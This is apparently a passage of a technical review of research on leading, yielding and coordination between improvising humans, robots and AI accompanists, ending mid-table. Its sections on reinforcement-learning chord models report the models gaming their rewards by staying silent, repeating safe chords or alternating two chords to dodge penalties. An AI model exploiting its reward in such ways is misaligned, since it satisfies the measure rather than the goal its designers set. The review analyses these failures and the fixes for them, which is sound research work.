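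The partners in every duo played different instruments, so the pitch signature may come partly from the trumpet or guitar rather than the player, as the researchers acknowledge. The shared rhythm may also come partly from the transcription. The researchers corrected automatic transcriptions by hand, adjusting the tempo and note lengths, and editing both parts of a take in the same way would have made them more alike. If the pattern holds up, an AI partner could join the human's rhythm, keep its own melodic style, and hold back a little after the human does something unexpected, which is a more interesting target than imitation. Nobody has yet tested whether duos that do more of this make better music.

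### Secret instructions

Setzler and Goldstone varied whether a partner could respond, while other researchers have changed a player's goal without telling the rest of the group.

IRCAM's *Corpus “Social cognition in improvised interactions”* describes 100 short duets that Jean-Julien Aucouturier and Clément Canonne recorded in Paris with 18 young professional musicians. In each duet, one player tried to express one of five attitudes (domineering, insolent, disdainful, conciliatory or caring) and the other tried to identify it. They sat in separate booths, where they could hear but not see each other. Both the partners and outside listeners, with or without musical training, could recognise the attitudes. Aucouturier and Canonne then altered recordings to find out what non-musicians were responding to. The harmonic fit between the parts affected how friendly a player seemed, and their fit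 in time affected how controlling the player seemed.

Choosing from a list of five is easier than recognising dominance unprompted. The timing result still matters for AI partners, since a system might seem domineering just because of when it plays. But a listener's impression of dominance would not be enough to show that the system had taken over.

Leadership can also be visible in how musicians move. *Temporal Coordination in Piano Duet Networked Music Performance* describes an experiment by Andrew Chang and colleagues in which string quartets played with an assigned leader, who was not always the first violinist. The assignment affected how the other players moved, even though they had not been told who was leading. However, the quartets played from scores, so their leaders could shape timing and expression but could not change the notes, which is where an improvising partner has the most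 room to take over.

In *Emergent Shared Intentions Support Coordination During Collective Musical Improvisations*, Goupil, Wolf and colleagues (2021) studied how free improvisers end a piece together, usually without a steady beat or closing chord to tell them it is over. In the first of four experiments, 12 trios of professionals played in separate booths, and each musician pressed a silent pedal when they began to look for an ending. At least two players pressed it in 25 of the 48 pieces. Their presses were 28 seconds apart on average, compared with 47 seconds for presses taken from different pieces by the same trio. The intention to stop was therefore either spreading between players or arising from something they could all hear.

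To test whether sharing the intention helped, the researchers gave players secret prompts through their headphones in 12 more pieces per trio. The word "ME" told a musician to find an ending for their own part, and "WE" told them to find one for the group. One, two or all three players received the same prompt. Players stopped an average of 10.5 seconds from the end of the piece with "ME" prompts and 5.3 seconds with "WE" prompts. Players who received no prompt also stopped closer to the others when their partners had heard "WE".

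Goupil and colleagues had expected the group goal to help most when all three players had it, but its advantage over the individual goal was clear only when two did. However, listeners who heard the last 50 seconds of selected pieces gave the highest ratings to endings where all three had the group goal.

The fourth experiment looked at how players picked up on another player's goal. The same listeners heard 17-second clips of a single musician, cut before anyone had stopped. They described the playing as repetitive in 50% of clips from before a prompt, 61% after "ME" and 72% after "WE". Fading or descending playing was about equally common after both prompts, so the musicians with a group goal were winding down but also making themselves easy to predict, which gave the others time to join them. Expert listeners could detect the group goal from these clips, but people with no musical background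 could not do so reliably.

The musicians signalled by varying less, whereas the robot in the legibility experiments showed its goal by exaggerating a movement. This could lead to misunderstandings with an AI accompanist like the one that learned to repeat a few safe chords. The model would repeat them because they earned reward in training, but an experienced improviser might reasonably take the repetition as a suggestion to finish.

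### How far players agree

The trios seem to have understood each other well enough to stop together, but players find it much harder to agree on a broader account of what happened in a performance. *What About Their Performance Do Free Jazz Improvisers Agree Upon?* (Pras, Schober and Spiro, 2017) repeated the method of *Jazz improvisers' shared understanding* with free jazz. The pianist Matthew Shipp and a saxophonist improvised together for the first time, for about 40 minutes, and this time the players could see each other. The players and two listeners from the same New York scene commented on two excerpts and later rated 302 statements taken from the comments.

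The performers had picked out different moments to talk about. Neither was more likely to agree with the other's statements than with an outside listener's, and their ratings agreed only moderately. They agreed more about the music than about what the performers had been thinking or doing. Two pairs of musicians have now shown this pattern, with and without a set tune and with and without being able to see each other, but two pairs is a very small sample.

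Musicians in larger groups partly agree on when something changed. Pras and colleagues summarise work by Canonne and Garnier, who asked free improvisers to mark each moment when they significantly changed what they were playing. About two thirds of a musician's marks coincided with at least one partner's, but only 37% in trios and 12% in quartets coincided with everyone's.

Musicians may be better at reporting whom they followed than whom other players followed. Timmers, Endo and colleagues (2014), in *Synchronization and leadership in string quartet performance*, asked the members of a quartet who had depended on whom in a piece by Haydn. What each player said about their own dependence matched the timing data fairly well. When describing one another, they tended to give the textbook answer that the first violin leads, although the first violinist had been following the cello. People testing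 an AI partner would probably do better to ask players "When did you change what you were playing because of the system?" than "Did the system lead?"

### Initiation and acknowledgement

Ma's *H2H Music Improv* describes a 2026 dataset of six hours of free duo improvisation by five expert musicians, with separate audio for each player and synchronised video. Each musician marked their own intentions and what they thought their partner intended. The eventual aim is to build this kind of human-to-human (H2H) communication into AI systems from the start, instead of giving them fixed modes such as call and response.

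The marks follow a model that Ma and colleagues developed with expert improvisers over six months. It has two actions, each of which happens at a point in time. An initiation puts forward something new, and an acknowledgement takes up what the partner has put forward. The actions produce three states, which last for a while:

| State | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Proposal | One player has made an initiation, which is awaiting acknowledgement |
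| Negotiation | Players have made initiations, but nobody has taken them up |
| Stability | A player has acknowledged an initiation, and both now share the material |

Suppose a pianist and a cellist have settled on playing long, quiet notes together, so they are in stability. The pianist starts a short, repeated figure low on the keyboard. This initiation puts the duo in a proposal. Four seconds later the cellist begins sliding up to high notes. This is a second initiation, and since neither idea has been taken up, they are now in negotiation. After a few more seconds the cellist abandons the slides and plucks the pianist's rhythm. This acknowledges the first initiation, and they return to stability with new material.

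Now suppose the cellist meant the plucking as a new idea and had hardly noticed the piano's rhythm. The cellist would mark an initiation where the pianist marked an acknowledgement. One would think the duo was in negotiation, and the other that it was stable. Ma calls this difference the intent-perception gap. An ordinary recording would not reveal it, and it may help explain how two players can perform well and then give such different accounts of what they did.

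Stability alone doesn't show that a partnership is balanced. If the cellist acknowledges all ten of the pianist's initiations and the pianist acknowledges none of the cellist's, the duo could be stable most of the time with the pianist always leading. Researchers could measure the share of initiations that each partner acknowledges. If an AI system acknowledged few initiations from a human who wanted to be heard, that would be good evidence of takeover. A high share might be misleading, because a system that echoed every sound would appear to acknowledge everything, including mistakes the musician wanted it to ignore.

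The model's categories depend on the judgement of a small group of experts. A player can also respond by deliberately doing the opposite, and it isn't obvious whether that is an acknowledgement, a new initiation or both. A system would have to make such decisions from the sound alone, without the interviews and replays that help people label a recording afterwards.

### From human pairs to human–AI pairs

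These experiments are a useful guide to AI partners because in most of the duet and trio experiments the musicians could not see each other. They still recognised attitudes, spread intentions and synchronised their notes. A music model without a face or body lacks the cues that Dannenberg gets from a fellow trumpeter's breath, but the human players managed without those cues too, so their absence does not excuse a model that coordinates badly.

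The ghost recordings also provide a lower limit for judging an AI partner. Researchers could have each musician play with another person, with the AI system and with a recording, without telling the musician which is which. If the system does no better than the recording, it probably isn't adapting in any way that matters to the musician. Comparing the system only with a human partner, or only with an older model, would not reveal this.

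Smooth coordination is weaker evidence that both partners are contributing when one of them is a machine. *Synchrony in Joint Action Is Directed by Each Participant's Motor Control System* describes a one-person mirror game in which people copied computer-generated movements, and the researchers looked for the same jitter-free motion that marks togetherness between two people. It is reasonable to suppose that two people in a leaderless round both contribute to such motion, but when a machine moves predictably, the human can do all the predicting and adjusting.

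It is less certain that people would treat a machine's actions as intentional. The musicians in Goupil and colleagues' trios knew that their partners were musicians who would want a good ending, so they had reason to interpret a repeated figure. Someone who thinks of their partner as software might ignore the same figure or read far more into it than the system's workings justify. Setzler and Goldstone's pianists knew that they might be playing with a recording and still adapted to it, which suggests that at least basic rhythmic and harmonic responses don't depend on being sure that the partner is playing live.

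The choice of human pair also matters. Pras and colleagues summarise a study of 19 Paris conservatory students, which found that free improvisers who classify sounds in similar ways are more likely to have played together. *Musical coordination in a large group without plans nor leaders* examines a large improvising orchestra whose members interacted most with the people they already knew. A duo that has played together for ten years is therefore a harsh standard for a system that a musician is trying for the first time. Setzler and Goldstone's pianists had never played with their partners before, so their live duets are a fairer standard.

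## Experiments with robots and virtual partners in rhythm and dance

An experimenter can make a machine adapt exactly half as much as it did the day before by changing a number in its program, but a pianist could not do this on request. Researchers can therefore vary a machine's rule for leading, signalling or yielding and compare how people respond.

Simple movements allow the tightest experimental control. Zhai and colleagues used a mathematical model of two mirror-game players to drive an avatar that improvised with a person in real time. In a related method, the human dynamic clamp, a person moves a hand while watching and responding to a virtual hand on a screen. Equations drive the virtual hand, using the person's movements as input. The experimenter can make the virtual hand respond more or less strongly, or make it tend to move against the person while the person is trying to move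 with it. This was impossible with the ghost recordings in the piano duets, because a recording doesn't respond. But moving one hand back and forth is only a small part of dancing, and studies with richer movement or music have mostly made less controlled comparisons with few participants.

### A virtual dancer that takes the lead

*Turn-Taking with Improvisational Co-Creative Agents* (Winston and Magerko, 2017) tests whether people enjoy dancing with a virtual partner that sometimes leads. The installation, LuminAI, tracks a person with a depth camera and projects a virtual dancer called VAI beside an image of the person. In the ordinary version, VAI copies or varies each of the person's gestures, and does something random only if the person stands still or repeats a gesture for too long. In the turn-taking version, VAI can also lead, mostly by performing gestures stored from earlier dancing,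 sometimes without using anything the person is doing.

In ballroom dancing the leader is fixed beforehand, but in free dancing no movement reliably signals a change of lead. Someone who stops may be offering the lead or just pausing. Winston and Magerko therefore made the switch probabilistic. About once a second, the program updated the probabilities of three options: carrying on, keeping the same role but trying a different kind of movement to re-engage the person, or swapping roles. These probabilities depended on how long VAI had been in its role and on the energy, speed and size of the person's movements. For example, when VAI was following, it became more likely to take over the longer the person stood still. Its body turned red when it led and blue when it followed.

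Eleven people, most of them students and most inexperienced at dancing, tried both versions for three to seven minutes each, in random order. Eight noticed a difference, and seven of those described it correctly. Even so, seven of the eleven preferred the version without turn-taking. Five found the turn-taking version more awkward, and the other six noticed no difference in awkwardness.

The reasons people gave for their choice can be set out as follows:

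| Reason for the choice | Chose ordinary version | Chose turn-taking version |
|---|---|---|
| Thought it copied them more | 4 | 1 (mistakenly) |
| Liked that it copied them less | 0 | 2 |
| Found it more natural and a better source of ideas | 1 | 0 |
| Couldn't tell them apart, chose the one tried second | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 |

The totals are weak evidence, since eleven coin tosses give at least seven heads 27% of the time. The reasons people gave are more informative. Of the eight who noticed a difference, five chose the version they believed copied them more, including one who had mixed the two up. The awkwardness ratings are slightly stronger evidence than the totals, since five people answering at random would all lean the same way only one time in 16.

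Winston and Magerko suggest that people may prefer an agent that follows, but they also consider whether the participants had too little time to get used to the system. Seven of the eleven preferred whichever version they tried second, so familiarity probably mattered. A dance course has since given students much longer with LuminAI. Only two participants worked out what the colours meant while dancing, and a third did so when watching the video afterwards. One thought red meant that VAI was thinking, and another thought it meant hesitation. So for most of them, VAI stopped following at unpredictable moments and for no visible reason.

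Another problem with concluding that people dislike being led is that VAI did little to adapt to its partner when it led. A human leader can slow down when the follower gets lost, or build on something the follower does. One participant found VAI interesting to watch but wasn't sure "we were interacting", and many seem to have felt more ignored by the turn-taking version. The experiment compared a responsive follower with a partner that led part of the time and responded little while leading, so it can't separate a dislike of being led from a dislike of being ignored. Being ignored seems the better explanation, partly because of an earlier experiment with a drumming robot.

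### A drumming robot that cuts in

In *Emergent Dynamics of Turn-Taking Interaction in Drumming Games with a Humanoid Robot*, Kose-Bagci, Dautenhahn and Nehaniv describe a 2008 experiment with Kaspar, a child-sized humanoid robot. Twelve adults played three drumming games of three minutes each, in which the person and the robot took turns. The robot's rule for starting and stopping its turns changed from one game to the next, and nobody told the participants how the games differed.

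To decide when to start, the robot compared the time it had waited, x, with a threshold, Th, set by the length of its own last turn. Each rule gives a probability of starting:

step rule: 0 while x is less than Th, then 1

linear rule: x / Th

hyperbolic rule: 1 − 1/x

The robot used the same three formulas to decide when to stop, with x as the number of beats it had played and Th as the number the person had played in their last turn. The hyperbolic rule has no threshold, so it doesn't depend on how much the person has just played. Under that rule, the robot has a 50% chance of stopping after two beats and a 75% chance after four.

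The linear rule looks like a gentler version of the step rule, but it produced a much pushier robot. The step rule guarantees the person a full turn, while the linear rule gives the robot a small chance of coming in at every moment, and the small chances add up. If the threshold were 1.5 seconds and the robot checked ten times a second, it would come in within half a second about two times out of three. The averages per game show what happened in practice:

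| | Step rule | Linear rule | Hyperbolic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's share of the playing time | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Beats the person played | 113 | 117 | 112 |
| Beats the robot registered | 72 | 26 | 50 |
| Beats the robot played | 99 | 153 | 158 |
| People who liked this game most | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| People who liked it least | 3 | 8 | 1 |

People drummed about the same amount in all three games. But the robot did not register beats while it was playing, and under the linear rule it picked up only about a fifth of theirs. Kose-Bagci and colleagues describe the robot as the leader for most of that game. It led by playing over the person, and some participants called it rude.

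Winston and Magerko cite this result as evidence that people dislike a machine that leads most of the time, and propose changing LuminAI to let the human lead more. But under the hyperbolic rule, the robot and the person had equal time, and the robot led about as often as it followed. Half the participants liked that game best, and only one liked it least. People seem willing to accept a machine leading half the time if it also lets them finish. With twelve participants, this is only suggestive, and familiarity affected the results here too, since seven of them liked their last game best.

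Some participants thought the robot was interrupting them in a structured way to tell them something, although its timing came from simple formulas and random numbers. An improviser might likewise mistake a machine's random entry for a musical suggestion and change course, in which case the machine would be leading by accident.

### Breaking off when a person begins to act

Yielding means stopping or changing one's action because the partner has begun to lead. In *Timing in Multimodal Turn-Taking Interactions*, Chao and Thomaz tested a simple form of yielding. Sixteen people each worked with a humanoid robot called Simon to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which they moved five coloured cups between three pegs under rules about their order. The person and the robot could both act at any time, but they had to share the space above the pegs.

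Robots usually finish any action they begin. Chao and Thomaz instead split each action into starting, continuing and stopping, so that the robot could stop at any point. With eight participants, the robot stopped reaching and looked at the person if their hand approached the same peg. It also stopped talking if the person made a move while it was asking for one. With the other eight, it always finished its reaches and sentences.

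| Average result | Robot always finished | Robot broke off |
|---|---|---|
| Time to solve the puzzle | 4.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Moves by the robot | 13.3 | 8.8 |
| Spoken requests by the robot | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| Share of the time the person spent making moves | 10.8% | 16.2% |
| Agreement that there were awkward moments (1 to 7) | 5.5 | 3.75 |

The time saving is barely significant, and only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. The drop in the robot's moves and requests is clearer. People who worked with the yielding robot were also more likely to say they had contributed at least as much as it had to working out the solution, while one person in the other group called the robot "a soloist".

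A simulation helps to explain the result. Chao and Thomaz ran the same robot program 200 times with simulated users who differed in speed, accuracy, obedience to the robot's requests and initiative (the share of time they spent making moves). In these runs, breaking off alone made no significant difference to the solution time. The real participants in the two groups didn't differ significantly in speed, accuracy or obedience either, but those with the yielding robot showed more initiative. So the robot's yielding seems to have helped mainly by encouraging people to do more. The simulation couldn't show this effect because each simulated user's initiative was fixed in advance. Anyone who tests a yielding accompanist only against simulated musicians with fixed habits could also miss its main benefit.

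Letting people do more of the work was efficient because they moved the cups faster than this robot did. Chao and Thomaz acknowledge that yielding might slow the task if the robot were fast. Yielding is also harder in music. A hand moving towards a peg is an obvious bid for control, and the robot can simply withdraw. An accompanist can't fall silent every time the soloist plays a note, because both are supposed to play at once. It has to yield partially, for instance by keeping the beat while dropping its own melodic idea, and it has to distinguish a bid for the lead from ordinary playing.

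### Loudness, nods and gaze

*The Creation of a Multi-Human, Multi-Robot Interactive Jam Session* (Weinberg, Blosser and colleagues, 2009) describes how the percussion robot Haile recognised a human drummer's bid to lead as they improvised together. If the drummer played loudly or densely, Haile treated the drummer as the leader, followed the beat, recorded what it heard and played a simple accompaniment. If the drummer played softly or sparsely, Haile took the lead, keeping a fixed tempo with one arm and improvising with the other by transforming the rhythms it had recorded. In terms of the phase correction model, Haile's correction gain was zero when it led.

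The rule is easy to learn because the drummer can take the lead back at any time by playing louder. But the robot treats any quiet playing as a signal to take over. A confident drummer who plays very quietly for effect would set off a robot solo, and a nervous beginner who plays timidly would give up the lead. Winston and Magerko describe another version of the rule, in which a change of beat marked the human as leader and the robot took over once the human had played steadily for a while. Under that version, a drummer would lose the lead by holding a groove. To avoid mistaking quiet playing for an invitation, a marimba robot by Ye and colleagues looked for a nod as well as a fall in the musician's volume before taking its turn.

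The same jam session included Shimon, a marimba-playing robot with four arms. Its physical head was still being built, so it had an animated one on a screen. The head nodded in time with the human drummer, or with the keyboard player if nobody was drumming. It also turned towards whichever player scored highest on a measure of interest that combined loudness, density of notes and other factors, to signal that Shimon was listening to that player for new material. When Shimon scored highest, it looked down at its arms. If the keyboard player was silent for long enough, Shimon began a solo. Weinberg and colleagues report only informal observations, including a keyboard player who felt strongly influenced by Haile's rhythms, so the session doesn't show whether the nods and glances helped anyone.

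Hoffman and Weinberg (2011), in *Interactive improvisation with a robotic marimba player*, ran a more controlled test of whether seeing Shimon helps pianists synchronise with it. Six experienced pianists each played the opening phrase of the jazz tune "Jordu" 90 times. The robot answered with three chords, and the pianist tried to place a bass note exactly on each one. The researchers varied how accurately the robot kept time and whether the pianist could see it, only hear it, or hear electronic notes instead. Seeing the robot helped when its timing was uncertain, and helped more in slow passages. When the robot was predictable, the pianists could rely on their own sense of the beat.

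Part of the explanation may be that Shimon has to show some of its plan to play on time. Sliding an arm along the marimba can take more than a second, while the mallet takes less than 90 milliseconds to fall. The program therefore moves the arms into place early and leaves only the strike for the last moment. A pianist who can see the arms gets a warning that the chord is coming, without the robot making any extra movement. On this evidence, musicians playing with a chord model would most need to see its plans when it is least predictable.

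Visual contact between Shimon and the pianist also affected audiences, who rated Shimon as more responsive and more inspired by the pianist when the two had it. Shimon took its musical input from the piano keys, not from a camera, so being visible to the pianist could change its playing only by changing how the pianist played. A machine can evidently seem more responsive even when its rule for responding stays the same.

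### One dancer or three with a robot arm

Earlier experiments used drums and screens, while more recent work uses machines that share a dancer's space. In *A Constructed Response* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), nine professional dancers improvised with an industrial-style robot arm on a stand. Each dancer first created movement sequences by moving the arm's joints by hand while a computer recorded them. The arm then replayed the sequences to music, first with one dancer and, in a later workshop, with groups of three.

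When dancing alone with the robot arm, people moved more continuously and felt closer to it. In groups of three, they used more of the space, stopped and restarted more, and mostly watched each other. One dancer said she ignored the robot completely in the group and that it became her background. Another explained that energy directed at a fellow dancer could change what happened, while with the robot "nothing will change". The solo session always came first, so some of the loss of interest may have been the novelty wearing off. Still, the second dancer's explanation is convincing, because a robot that can't respond has little to hold people's attention when their other partners can.

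The arm could not adapt, and neither could the recorded pianists in Setzler and Goldstone's experiment, who seemed to lead their live partners. Several dancers, however, said that they were leading the arm, probably because they had created its movements themselves and knew what was coming. One said that she was responding to her own earlier design. She couldn't influence the arm during the dance, and another dancer pointed out that it wouldn't stop if it was about to hit her.

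Measuring sense of agency by asking people whether they feel in control can be misleading. A musician who has chosen an AI system's settings, or supplied the recordings it learned from, might feel in charge of a performance even if the system never responds to anything she plays.

### Leading and following through touch

In partner dances such as the waltz, the leader steers partly by pressing on the other person's arms and body. *Somatic Safety* (2025) notes that in most research on dancing with robots, people have danced near the robots without being encouraged to touch them. An early exception was Ms DanceR (2003), which moved on a wheeled base and followed a human partner by sensing the forces between them. Later humanoids adjusted their steps to contact forces in a box step, or led a person with arm movements that gave way under pressure.

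*Alter-Art* (2026) presents a robot that a dancer holds in a waltz-inspired position. The dancer steers it with hand movements, which the system turns into motion without needing to measure force. A dancer reported that neither was guiding the other and that they moved together in perfect harmony. She felt that she shared the lead with a machine she was operating, the reverse of the mismatch in the robot-arm study, where dancers felt that they led a machine they couldn't influence. The experience may well be valuable to her, but a rating of shared leadership would be a poor measure of what the robot contributed.

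In October 2026, Chen, Jia and Chen (2026), in *CoDance*, reported a humanoid that follows a person while the two hold both hands. They trained its control program in simulation from a single 9.7-second video of two people dancing. A video contains no information about force, so they added simulated pushes and pulls and taught the robot how far each hand should give way:

distance the hand moves = force / stiffness

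At the real robot's stiffness setting of 140 newtons per metre, a steady pull of 14 newtons, about the weight of a full litre-and-a-half bottle, should move the hand 10 centimetres. In simulation, the hands moved about 80% of the intended distance, compared with about 20% for a version trained to stick to its planned movement. The robot decides where to step using motion-capture markers that track the person's pelvis and knees, rather than the pull on its hands.

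To check that the robot was following its partner and not just repeating the video, the researchers changed what it could observe in simulation. It completed 99.6% of trials with normal information about the partner and 0% with none, though the second test was unfair because training had never included a missing partner. A better test reversed the partner's movements but left the robot's reference clip unchanged, so the partner came forward when the clip was suited to a retreat. The robot then completed only 29% of trials. This suggests that it uses what it observes but copes with a partner's choices mainly when they match the clip.

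Chen and colleagues completed three runs on the real robot with one human partner. The longest lasted 39 seconds, and the robot didn't fall in any of them. It stayed within 10 centimetres of the intended distance for 73% to 93% of each run. In the longer runs, the dance moved forward and backward in time with the reference clips, so the person presumably had to change direction when the clips did. The robot adapts its steps and arm movements to its partner, but the clip largely determines which way the couple travels. A dancer who wanted to do something else would have the same difficulty as the pianist whose accompanist stays in C major, and the robot might also fall.

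This is a large technical advance on the earlier machines, but it isn't yet an experiment on leadership, because the researchers didn't collect ratings from the partner or compare different rules for yielding. The robot-arm study did ask dancers about leading and following, but its arm never adapted. So the small comparisons with LuminAI and Kaspar, though older, remain more direct evidence of how people respond to a machine's rule for sharing the lead.

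Other dance models don't work live. Wang, Zerkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Dyads*, trained a model on 41 minutes of contemporary duets to generate a partner for a recorded dancer. It produces the partner's movements one frame at a time, as a live system would, but it has the recorded dancer's whole sequence from the start, so it can appear to anticipate a turn that it has already been given. Wang and colleagues also describe earlier work on pairs of Lindy Hop dancers that predicts movement from what both have done so far, which is closer to what a live partner needs. But predicting a recorded dancer is still easier than dancing with a live one, who may change course because of what the model does. Chen and colleagues' robot does run live, but its simulated partner in training replayed a fixed movement, so the robot couldn't affect what that partner did next.

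## Training an accompanist in simulation and testing it with musicians

ReaLchords, the chord model that recovered from a sudden key change in simulation, learned in much the same way as the dancing humanoid. It trained on melodies from a collection of pop songs, and the melodies did not change in response to the chords it played. Researchers have since tested such models with partners that do respond, first a simulated one and then people, and the results differed between the two.

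### Choosing a chord before hearing the note

Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues divide each song into sixteenth notes, four to a beat. At each step t, the melody x starts a note, holds one or is silent. The model starts or holds one of 5,041 chords, y, or leaves a silence. To play live, it has to choose by the online rule:

probability of yₜ, given x₁ … xₜ₋₁ and y₁ … yₜ₋₁

The rule leaves out xₜ, the note that will sound with the chord. An offline model has the whole melody, all T steps of it:

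probability of yₜ, given x₁ … x_T and y₁ … yₜ₋₁

The researchers trained an offline model and an online model on the same songs and measured how often the melody note belonged to the chord. In the original songs, it belonged 71% of the time, since good melodies also pass through notes outside the chord. The offline model reached 64% and the online model 37%. A three-note chord picked at random would contain a given note 25% of the time, so the online model's advantage over guessing was about a third of the offline model's.

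Lack of foresight explains only part of that loss. When the researchers supplied the correct chords for the first eight beats, the online model then did about as well as the others. It did badly when it started without them, because its first chords were usually wrong and it couldn't recover.

### Imitation without practice at recovery

Both models had learned by imitation. Training adjusts the model to make each chord in a song as probable as possible, given the music before it. That music is all the songwriter's during training, but in live play it includes the model's own chords. This leads to a problem called exposure bias, in which one bad chord leaves the model in a situation unlike any in the songs, making another bad chord more likely.

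The imitation model in *RL-Duet* (Jiang, Jin and colleagues, 2020) predicted 83.75% of the symbols correctly when continuing a real Bach duet, but produced flat lines with many repeated pitches when it had to build on its own notes. If its errors were independent, it would depart from Bach within half a bar (eight sixteenth notes) about three times in four. A departure need not sound wrong, but the model's later predictions would then build on music that Bach didn't write.

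### Rewards and a teacher with the whole melody

Reinforcement learning trains the model to continue from its own mistakes. The model adds chords to a melody step by step under the online rule. The training program then scores the finished result and adjusts the model to make high-scoring choices more likely.

ReaLchords gets its scores from two kinds of reward model, which Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues trained without human ratings. The first turns a melody and a chord sequence into two lists of numbers, and learns to make the lists similar when both parts come from the same song and dissimilar when they don't. The second takes both parts together and estimates the probability that they are a real pair rather than a random one. The first kind improved harmony more, and the second improved timing more.

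The offline model also serves as a teacher. The training objective is

reward − β × (divergence of the online model from the offline model)

where β sets how much the teacher counts. Suppose the melody is about to reach an F sharp. The teacher, which has the whole melody, gives D major a probability of 0.95 and C major 0.05, while the student gives each of them 0.5. The divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) = 0.83

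If the student raises D major to 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.14. But the student has no access to the F sharp, so it can lower the penalty only by learning to anticipate that note from the earlier ones that tend to lead to it.

Training with the teacher alone, without the reward models, raised the share of melody notes in the chord from 37% to 46%. The full ReaLchords reached 48%, and a variant whose reward models also judged short fragments reached 54%. When the researchers had the teacher correct the student on the songs' original chords instead of the student's own, the share was 35%, no better than plain imitation. So most of the benefit seems to come from correcting the student in situations that its own chords created.

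Ten musicians then compared a total of 192 pairs of eight-second clips. They preferred both versions of ReaLchords to the model trained only by the teacher, and preferred that model to one trained only by imitation.

The model also learned to score well by not playing. Without the researchers' added penalties, it was silent for 28% of the time the melody was sounding, compared with 3% in the original songs. Silence can't clash with anything, and the harmony measure skips silent steps. A penalty for silence, which doesn't apply to the first two beats, removed most of it, but the model still tended to wait a few beats before playing. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues compare this to human players, who often wait for several bars when improvising with someone new.

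### Why safe chords pay

A penalty for silence leaves another shortcut open, which is to repeat a few chords that fit almost anything. Take an eight-note melody in C major. One accompanist holds a C major chord throughout, and the other moves from C major to A minor, F major and back:

| Melody note | C | E | G | A | G | F | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive chord | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
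| Note in chord? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Varied chord | C | C | Am | Am | F | F | C | C |
| Note in chord? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Both score six out of eight, or 75%, so the measure can't tell them apart.

The comparison also overstates how well the varied accompanist would do, because the chords were chosen with the melody already known. Suppose instead that the model can predict the next note only from how common each note is in C major: 20% each for C, E and G, 15% for D, 10% each for F and A, and 5% for B. A C major chord then fits 60% of the time, A minor 50%, and F major or G major 40%. A model rewarded only for fit would play C major every time. Better anticipation would make other chords worth the risk, but whenever the model is unsure, the reward still favors C major.

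ReaLchords uses learned reward models instead of this simple count, but they had a similar weakness. They were trained on real pairs of melody and chords and on randomly mixed pairs, so even the bad examples contained chord sequences that a person had written. The models therefore didn't learn to give dull sequences lower scores.

Jiang and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that a single reward network could give high scores to boring music. They used four networks together and added a rule against repeating a pitch many times. When Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues tried a similar approach with chords, their model played one chord over and over. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) lists coherent but repetitive output as a known hazard of reinforcement learning for live jamming.

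ReaLchords's chord lengths varied less than those in the songs it learned from. Most of its chords lasted two or four beats. The spread of chord lengths in the songs was equivalent to about nine equally common lengths, compared with about four in ReaLchords. Rules against repetition only partly help. In Wu, Brade and colleagues' later version, the model is penalized if it plays the same chord more than four times in a row, but it can avoid the penalty by alternating between two chords. One musician who tried it complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

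### Measuring variety

To measure the loss of variety across many accompaniments, Wu, Brade and colleagues used the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, designed as a count of how many effectively different items a collection contains. The calculation starts from a table K of the similarity between every pair of n items, with 1 meaning identical. Dividing the table by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and the score is

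exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

If all n items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If all are completely dissimilar, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. Two chord sequences with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, so together they count as 1.38 sequences.

Wu, Brade and colleagues describe the score as the entropy of the eigenvalues, but the original definition takes the exponential of that entropy. The error seems to be only in the wording. The entropy for n chord sequences can't exceed ln n, so if their highest reported value, 29.5, were an entropy, it would have required more than six trillion sequences. The published numbers make sense only as effective counts, which the original definition produces.

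Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality, since random chords would also be varied. The score compares whole sequences with each other, so a model that held one chord throughout each song, but used a different chord for each key, could score as varied even though it would be dull to play with. The similarities also come from a chord encoder in one of the reward models, so the score isn't independent of what the training rewarded.

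### Adding a discriminator

Wu, Brade and colleagues address this problem with generative adversarial post-training (GAPT), which takes place after the model's initial training by imitation. GAPT adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in real songs. The discriminator is trained on the model's latest output, so it can learn to recognise whatever shortcut the model is currently using, which the fixed reward models could not do.

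If the discriminator puts the probability that a sequence came from a real song at D, the model earns an extra reward of

−ln(1 − D)

The extra reward is 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.30 when D is 0.9. The training program adds it to the coherence reward and the rule-based penalties with equal weight. Alternating between two safe chords fits the melody but doesn't look like a song, so it loses the extra reward, while a realistic progression that ignores the melody loses the coherence reward.

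A discriminator that improves too fast rejects everything and gives the model no signal about what would be better, so the researchers train it in two phases. For the first 200 of the model's 1,000 updates, they update the discriminator once for every five updates of the model. After that, they update it only when the model's extra reward, averaged over the model's last three updates, rises above 1.0. For a single sequence, that corresponds to a D of about 0.63, so the discriminator improves only once it has begun to misclassify the model's output. It received 40 updates in the first phase and 27 during the model's other 800 updates.

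The discriminator receives the chords without the melody. Giving it both reduced the variety of the results, perhaps because it could then memorise particular songs more easily. Doubling the weight on the discriminator cut the share of melody notes in the chord from 50% to 46% without increasing variety. The hand-written rules were still necessary. When the researchers removed them, the model exploited the remaining rewards with sequences that weren't valid chords, so the people training the model still have to look for shortcuts that the discriminator doesn't prevent.

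### From fixed melodies to a simulated partner

Wu, Brade and colleagues tested the models with melodies from existing songs, with a second model that improvised a melody, and with musicians. In the table, "fit" is the share of time in which the melody note belongs to the chord, and "variety" is the Vendi Score. Variety scores are comparable only within a column because they depend partly on the number of sequences used to calculate them.

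| | Fixed melodies: fit | Fixed melodies: variety | Melody model: fit | Melody model: variety | Musicians: fit | Musicians: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 36.8% | 29.5 | 65.0% | 18.1 | 44.8% | 12.5 |
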